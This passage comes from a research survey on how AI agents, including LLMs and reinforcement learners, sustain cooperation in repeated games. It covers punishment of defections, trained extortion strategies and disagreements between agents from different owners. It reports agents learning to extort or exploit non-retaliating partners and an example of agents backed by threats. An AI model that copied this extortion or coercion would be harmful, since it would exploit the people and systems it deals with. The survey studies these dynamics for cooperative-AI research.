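Such caution could matter after a partner's first defection. In the two-type example, cooperating is then worth 6.4 on average and defecting 6.3, but defecting is less risky. A model that avoids risk when the averages are close would probably defect and lose the cooperation of a partner that had only made a mistake.

### Following a belief through the reasoning

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed one model's view of its opponent sentence by sentence through its reasoning. The model, a small 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 from 2025, played 50 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds against each of five scripted opponents. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%.

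After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked two multiple-choice questions about which of the five strategies the opponent was using and what the model itself would play. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. The table gives the results before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Correctly identified, before | Correctly identified, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
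|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped a lot against the two simplest opponents. The high scores against the random player and grim trigger are weaker evidence that the model understood its opponent. Defecting is the best reply to random play, and to grim trigger once something has set it off, so the model could have chosen correctly out of general suspicion alone.

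Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections filled the visible history, the model increasingly mistook its tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

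After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, constant defection and a grim trigger that has been set off all leave the same visible record. Even a perfect Bayesian could not tell them apart, so part of this is not an error of inference. But a good player would test the partner by cooperating once. Under the payoffs in this experiment (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), the test loses a point if the partner keeps defecting. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the test restores cooperation and raises the model's expected total from 3.3 to 7. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The model instead settled into a belief that its own defections kept confirming, much like the agents in a self-confirming equilibrium.

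The researchers also decoded words from the model's internal activity. In 71% of rounds, they found words such as "punish" and "retaliate" that were absent from the written reasoning. These words appeared more often against tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against the two unconditional opponents. However, they were most common against the random player, which doesn't punish anything, so they may reflect the opponent's unpredictability more than a real threat.

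### How far does cooperation drop after a betrayal?

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, directly measured the response to betrayal by comparing how often a model cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation with how often it did so after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each played 200 games of 30 rounds, half against generous partners, which mostly cooperate, and half against "extortionate" ones, which defect often enough to stay ahead.

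| Model | Drop in cooperation after a betrayal (percentage points) | Extra cooperation with generous partners (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 93 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 47 | 33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28 | −12 |

In these games, a partner that defects on a reliable cooperator gains 2 points. If the model responds for only one round and the partner goes back to cooperating, the partner loses 3 points multiplied by the drop in the model's cooperation rate. That drop would have to exceed about 67 percentage points to deter a single defection. Only Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate fell that much, while Llama cooperated more after its partner defected.

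Jung and colleagues also reminded the models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. The reminder increased Qwen3-8B's extra cooperation with generous partners from 53 to 80 points but barely changed its response to betrayal. It did not help Llama. They conclude that thinking about a longer horizon restores reciprocity in reasoning models, but Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model that got the reminder in these games.

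A large drop in cooperation is not always good play, however. The extortionate partners follow fixed rules that reward cooperation. A player that always cooperates earns on average about 1.8 points a round from the harsher extortioner and 2.4 from the milder one, while a player that always defects earns 1. *SODE* describes Llama's behaviour as passive compliance that leaves it open to exploitation, but these partners won't change their rules if Llama stops cooperating. Withdrawing cooperation makes sense only if the partner might change its strategy or if others are watching.

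*SODE* also tested reputation in single-round games, where the model received a stranger's recent moves and a score that tallied them. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. But the score counts every defection the same way, including one that punished a cheat.

### What supplies the belief after a surprise?

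A language model rarely encounters the zero-probability moves that cause so much trouble in equilibrium theory. It predicts text by giving nearly every possible continuation some probability, so its prediction of a partner's next move gives defection at least a small probability. If the partner does defect, Bayes' rule still yields an updated belief.

A language model estimates how likely a mistake or a betrayal is by drawing on its training, including text about errors, grudges and confidence tricks, and on its prompt. These estimates need not come from an equilibrium, and they may not fit the actual partner.

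In the table of five opponents, the model recognised a constant defector from its record 91% of the time before reasoning, but a constant cooperator only 2% of the time, although it had equal access to both records. Training seems to have given the model a strong prior against unconditional cooperation, though the order of the multiple-choice options might also have contributed to the difference.

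When a model writes down its beliefs, however, it can give an event a probability of zero. Filbry and colleagues raised every reported probability to at least one in a million before comparing it with the Bayesian answer, because the calculation would have failed with a zero. A written zero may also be hard to revise. When the models that Li and colleagues tested wrote out their counts, they answered from the written total even if it was wrong. An agent that has written in its notes that its partner never defects might likewise keep trusting the notes after the partner defects.

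## Can agents be built or trained to punish in a way that holds?

Q-learners and language models often retaliate too weakly or too erratically to deter a partner that plans its deviations. A designer could instead program the punishment into the agent or train it to punish reliably. The agent must then be able to detect a deviation, impose a loss larger than the deviator's gain, and return to cooperation.

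### Writing the punishment in

Defection is easy to recognise in the prisoner's dilemma because it is one of only two moves. In most tasks, cooperating takes a long sequence of moves, and no move is labelled as a defection. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built an agent for such tasks called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). One of their test games was Coins, in which two players move around a 5-by-5 grid picking up coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

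Before it meets a partner, the agent trains against copies of itself in two ways. When each copy maximises its own reward, they learn to grab every coin. When each maximises the two players' combined reward, they learn to leave each other's coins alone. The agent keeps both policies and switches between them during the game:

1. At each step, it compares its partner's move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made.
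2. If the moves differ, it simulates the game many times from each of them, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains and goes on cooperating while the total is below a threshold, T.
4. Once the total passes T, it runs more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1.
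5. It plays selfishly for that many steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the partner gains 1 point from a single defection. With δ = 0.8 and α = 1.5, the agent would punish for two rounds, and the partner would lose 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 points, discounted to the start of the punishment.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if the policies and simulations are exact and selfish play hurts the partner enough, a fully informed partner can do no better than cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. Their theorem is about the partner's incentives and doesn't require the agent to gain from punishing. An agent that follows fixed rules will punish even if it gains nothing, at least until its owner changes the rules.

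The table gives results from 1,000 games of Coins for each pair of strategies. The last column shows how much a partner gains by always cooperating instead of playing selfishly.

| Strategy | Reward against a copy of itself | Loss to a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
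| amTFT | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Grim trigger reacted to the partner's moves instead of what the partner gained from them, so even a different route to the same coin could make it punish, and it played much like the selfish agent. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong where a player loses twice as much by conceding a point as it gains by scoring one. In Coins, a new agent trained against amTFT also learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

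Setting T and α involves trade-offs. In the running game, a threshold T of 2.5 would let a partner defect twice without punishment, but a threshold near zero would make the agent react to small errors in its own simulations. Raising α increases what a partner loses by defecting, but it also lengthens every mistaken punishment.

Mistaken punishments can be hard to stop, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish a partner's punishment from a fresh defection. Suppose two of these agents play the running game with two-round punishments and a threshold below 1, and A punishes B by mistake. B treats A's selfish play as a deviation and starts its own punishment one round later. When A goes back to cooperating, B is still defecting, so A starts punishing again, and the two never get back to mutual cooperation. From the start of the mistaken punishment, A gets about 7.8 points and B about 5.6, instead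 of 10 each. Abreu's penal codes avoid this because both players know whose punishment is under way. Pairs of amTFT agents did nearly as well in Coins as pairs of cooperators, so these cycles can't have been common there.

### When the owners choose learning rules

If nobody knows the environment beforehand, an agent can't train its two policies in advance. It has to learn while it plays, so its owner chooses a learning algorithm. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that these algorithms should be in equilibrium. In a learning equilibrium, no owner could earn more by submitting a different algorithm while the others keep theirs. They also wanted deviations to stop benefiting the deviator after a short time. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) addresses this requirement for auctions. Conjeaud's owners played a restricted version of this game, in which each chose an exploration rate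 for their Q-learner.

Even if two learning algorithms settle on a Nash equilibrium when they play each other, one owner might still do better with an algorithm that steers the other algorithm while it learns.

The working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) tries to construct a learning equilibrium that is both cooperative and forgiving. Its agents aim to maximise a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for everyone together, such as the sum of the payoffs. Play is divided into blocks. If the partner followed the cooperative learning rule throughout the last block, the agent spends the next one learning and then playing the cooperative policy. If the partner departed from the rule, the agent spends the next block learning and then playing a policy that holds the partner's payoff down, after which it returns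 to cooperation.

Their theorem assumes that each agent can check whether the other is following the rule, and it counts only long-run average payoffs. The punishment may still be too short. In the draft, an agent that sees a deviation keeps cooperating until the end of that block, then punishes for one block. With the running example's payoffs and blocks of about equal length, a partner that defected through every cooperative block would earn 3 points a round in one block and 1 in the next, averaging 2, the same as it would earn by cooperating. If defecting earned more than 3, the partner would gain, and the proof doesn't seem to allow for this. Punishing for several blocks would solve the problem.

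For cases where agents can't inspect each other, Clifton and Riché replaced the check with a statistical test. Their agent, L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat"), compares two explanations of its partner's recent moves: the series of policies a cooperative learner would have gone through, and whatever series fits the moves best. It punishes if the cooperative explanation fits worse in about 95% of random resamples of those moves.

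Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Coins they picked up only their own coins. When L-TFT played Coins against an ordinary selfish learner, its punishment pushed the learner's reward below what selfish learners earn when paired with each other, but L-TFT also earned very little. The method needed a fair amount of tuning. The test would have counted a partner as a defector for taking a different but equally good path to a coin, so Clifton and Riché trained the policies to stay somewhat random.

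Agents that see only their own moves and payoffs have a harder problem. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study learning rules that lead such agents to the outcome with the highest total payoff. They prove that for every rule of this kind, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another rule.

Shah and Marden examine a rule in which each player repeats its action while it is content and tries actions at random while it is not. A player with a low payoff is less likely to become content, and a single parameter sets how demanding each player is. If one player is w times as demanding as the rest, the group ends up maximising the sum of payoffs with that player's payoff multiplied by w. In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then scores 2 + 2w, and defection by the demanding player alone scores 3w. Once w is above 2, the group settles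 on the demanding player defecting while its partner cooperates. Shah and Marden suggest that preventing this kind of manipulation may require communication or coordination.

### Learning whom to punish

Some researchers give agents a separate punishing action that takes points away from another agent and usually loses the punisher some points too. Unlike withdrawing cooperation, this action can single out one member of a group. It also creates a temptation to let others do the punishing, on top of the temptation to defect.

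Dasgupta and Musolesi had groups of five reinforcement learners play the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each (*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, 2023). After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another game (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the experiment. In some experiments, they also chose their partners by reputation. An agent gained 1 point of reputation for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and lost 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator.

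An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher received a refund. With a refund of 7, the punisher still lost 3 points overall, and no group learned to punish or to cooperate. Choosing partners by reputation didn't help, although in theory a reputation for punishing defectors could have made up for the loss. With a refund of 12, the punisher gained 2 points overall, and every group learned to cooperate.

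Among the groups whose agents gave up reward to punish, those with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and learned to do so fastest, but they also had the lowest total reward because they kept punishing cooperators. Groups with only direct punishment punished cooperators heavily for roughly the first 140 episodes, and their cooperation rose sharply only at around episode 350. By the end, though, they had almost stopped punishing cooperators, and they earned the highest total reward despite cooperating slightly less than the others.

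These agents sustained cooperation through threats and with help from their environment, which identified defections for them and rewarded them for punishing correctly.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the labels nor the bounty. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt its own reward most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a uniform guess would, and the fine grows with that probability. For instance, when agents could contribute part of their points to a common pool, contributing nothing brought the full fine, contributing 0.1 brought 79% of it, and contributing 0.2 brought 70%.

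In their simplest game, five agents can each put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, losing 0.4. A non-contributor loses more than that if each of the other four agents fines it more than 0.1, so keeping the point is then worse than contributing it. In simulations, all agents contributed if the fine was at least 0.3, even when each fine cost the punisher 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

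The method also did well in four more complex games, including Coins. Most of the benefit came from the detector. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a random one, the agents' combined reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in Coins and from 119.6 to 31.8 in a game where four agents share the work of clearing snow.

However, a built-in rule makes the agents punish and lowers their own reward for doing so, so none of them can leave the job to the others. A comparison method that trained a second network to decide whom to punish didn't reach cooperation in any of the four games. Together with the results from Dasgupta and Musolesi, this suggests that learning agents will accept a loss to punish others only if somebody rewards them for it or gives them no choice.

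The rule also eases off when punishment isn't working. An agent starts by punishing every defection it detects, then lowers the probability of punishing according to how often past punishment failed to reduce defections. This saves points against a partner that would never have changed, but it also rewards a partner for continuing to defect. By the published formula, a partner that defects at a constant rate will face punishment with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive periods. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest the opposite for a persistent defector, raising α after each punishment. Easing off made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting.

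### Training with unfamiliar partners

Weis and colleagues trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma without giving them a punishment rule, fines or a detector. In each round, both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

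Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers used two quite different training methods, one that plans ahead with a predictive model and one that adjusts its behaviour directly, and both succeeded across ten runs. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

- Without the fixed strategies, the learning agents trained only against each other and ended up defecting.
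- With the fixed strategies still present, but with each opponent identified at the start of the game, the agents also ended up defecting.

The failure with identified opponents is surprising, since knowing who a partner is usually makes cooperation easier. Weis and colleagues explain it by extortion, in which a player makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps the larger share. In the running game, an extortioner might defect in a fifth of rounds against a partner that always cooperates, and much more often if the partner stops cooperating. If the partner keeps cooperating, it averages 1.6 points a round and the extortioner averages 2.2. The partner still does better than it would under mutual defection, which pays 1.

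Extortion works only on a partner that adapts to what it sees. Weis and colleagues tested each step of the explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in a way that made cooperation look like the best response.
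3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, as training continued, in their lasting behaviour.

An agent that knows its opponent from the start, or has met only one kind of opponent, has no reason to draw conclusions from the opponent's moves, so the opponent can't influence it by retaliating or rewarding it.

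This training also addresses the Q-learners' shortage of experience. Random strategies appear throughout training, and they include many that retaliate and many that don't, so the agents keep seeing what follows a defection. But the agents also learn to take advantage of partners that don't retaliate. Early in the mixed training, they defected heavily once they had identified such an opponent.

The last step is the least certain. With the method that adjusts behaviour directly, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Unlike the pricing experiments, theirs didn't force a trained agent to deviate and measure whether it lost by doing so. The equilibrium in their theoretical analysis, like a self-confirming equilibrium, would also allow agents to cooperate for fear of a punishment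 that wouldn't come. They tested only small networks, and only in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What if the agents disagree about what counts as a deviation?

The approaches leave the judgement of what is a deviation to different parts of the system.

| Approach | What counts as a deviation | Punishment | Return to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | A move that gains the partner more than the cooperative policy would | Selfish play | After enough steps to outweigh the gain |
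| L-TFT | Moves that a cooperative learner probably wouldn't make | A policy trained to lower the partner's reward | After a limited period |
| Direct and third-party punishment | Whatever the environment labels as defection | A fixed fine | Immediate, since fines don't interrupt play |
| Adaptive punishment | A move that the agent's own network rates as harmful to it | A fine that grows with the harm | Immediate, and fines become rarer if they don't work |
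| Training with unfamiliar partners | Nothing explicit | Whatever the agent has learned | Whatever the agent has learned |

Most of the successes come from agents that shared a designer and therefore an idea of what cooperation was, which agents from different companies may not share. Cooperation collapsed quickly when separately trained Q-learning sellers were matched, but those sellers had learned little beyond their own partner's habits. Even well-designed agents can fail to cooperate if each is enforcing a different agreement.

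*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A designer who wants the largest total will train an agent to expect B, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. A designer who cares most about the worse-off player will train one to expect S. A third might maximise the product of the payoffs, which favours tossing a coin to decide between both choosing B and both choosing S. The average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

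Suppose player 1's agent expects B and player 2's expects S, and each responds to a deviation by insisting on its own choice. Both will get nothing in every round, even though neither is trying to exploit the other and the arrangement each is enforcing would be better for both. Harsher or more reliable punishments would only make this worse.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several welfare functions and can switch to one that its partner also accepts. This substantially increased cooperation in their experiments, but the agent's flexibility also gives its partner a reason to be inflexible. In the game above, if player 2 knows that player 1 will accept either arrangement, it can insist on S and get 2 instead of 1. Making an agent easier to cooperate with therefore also makes it easier to exploit, a trade-off that Stastny and colleagues regard as fundamental.

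Clifton argues in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that agreeing on a welfare function would not be enough either. Different sets of strategies can produce the same payoffs but punish different actions. Agents may also start with different priors about how often partners make mistakes. One agent may then punish a defection that the other would have excused, and the other may see the punishment as unprovoked.

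Clifton's example is a demand for resources backed by a threat. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed to carrying the threat out. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 40 if the threat were carried out. It should then give in only if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 25%. A threatener that believes the target puts the chance at 50% will expect it to give in, and may commit. If the target actually puts the chance at 10%, it will refuse, and the committed threatener will carry out the threat, leaving both worse off. In Clifton's model this can't happen if both sides start from the same prior and know it.

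The owners could avoid these problems by building one agent together, or by agreeing in full on how their separate agents will behave. Clifton also considers agreements that cover only the most dangerous encounters. The owners might agree in advance on how to measure how well a probability fits the evidence both agents can see, and have both agents use the probability that fits best. Averaging the probabilities the agents report would be simpler, but the target of a threat would have a reason to understate how credible it found the threat. Contracts could also remove some of the ambiguity, if somebody can enforce them.

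One reader objected that owners able to coordinate this closely could deploy a single agent instead, and that the underlying problem is that agents don't know who their partner is. Another replied that owners may be able to agree on rules for only a few of the situations their agents will meet. Agents will then still have to interpret some of each other's moves without an agreed rule, and a mild, short punishment limits the damage if they misread one.
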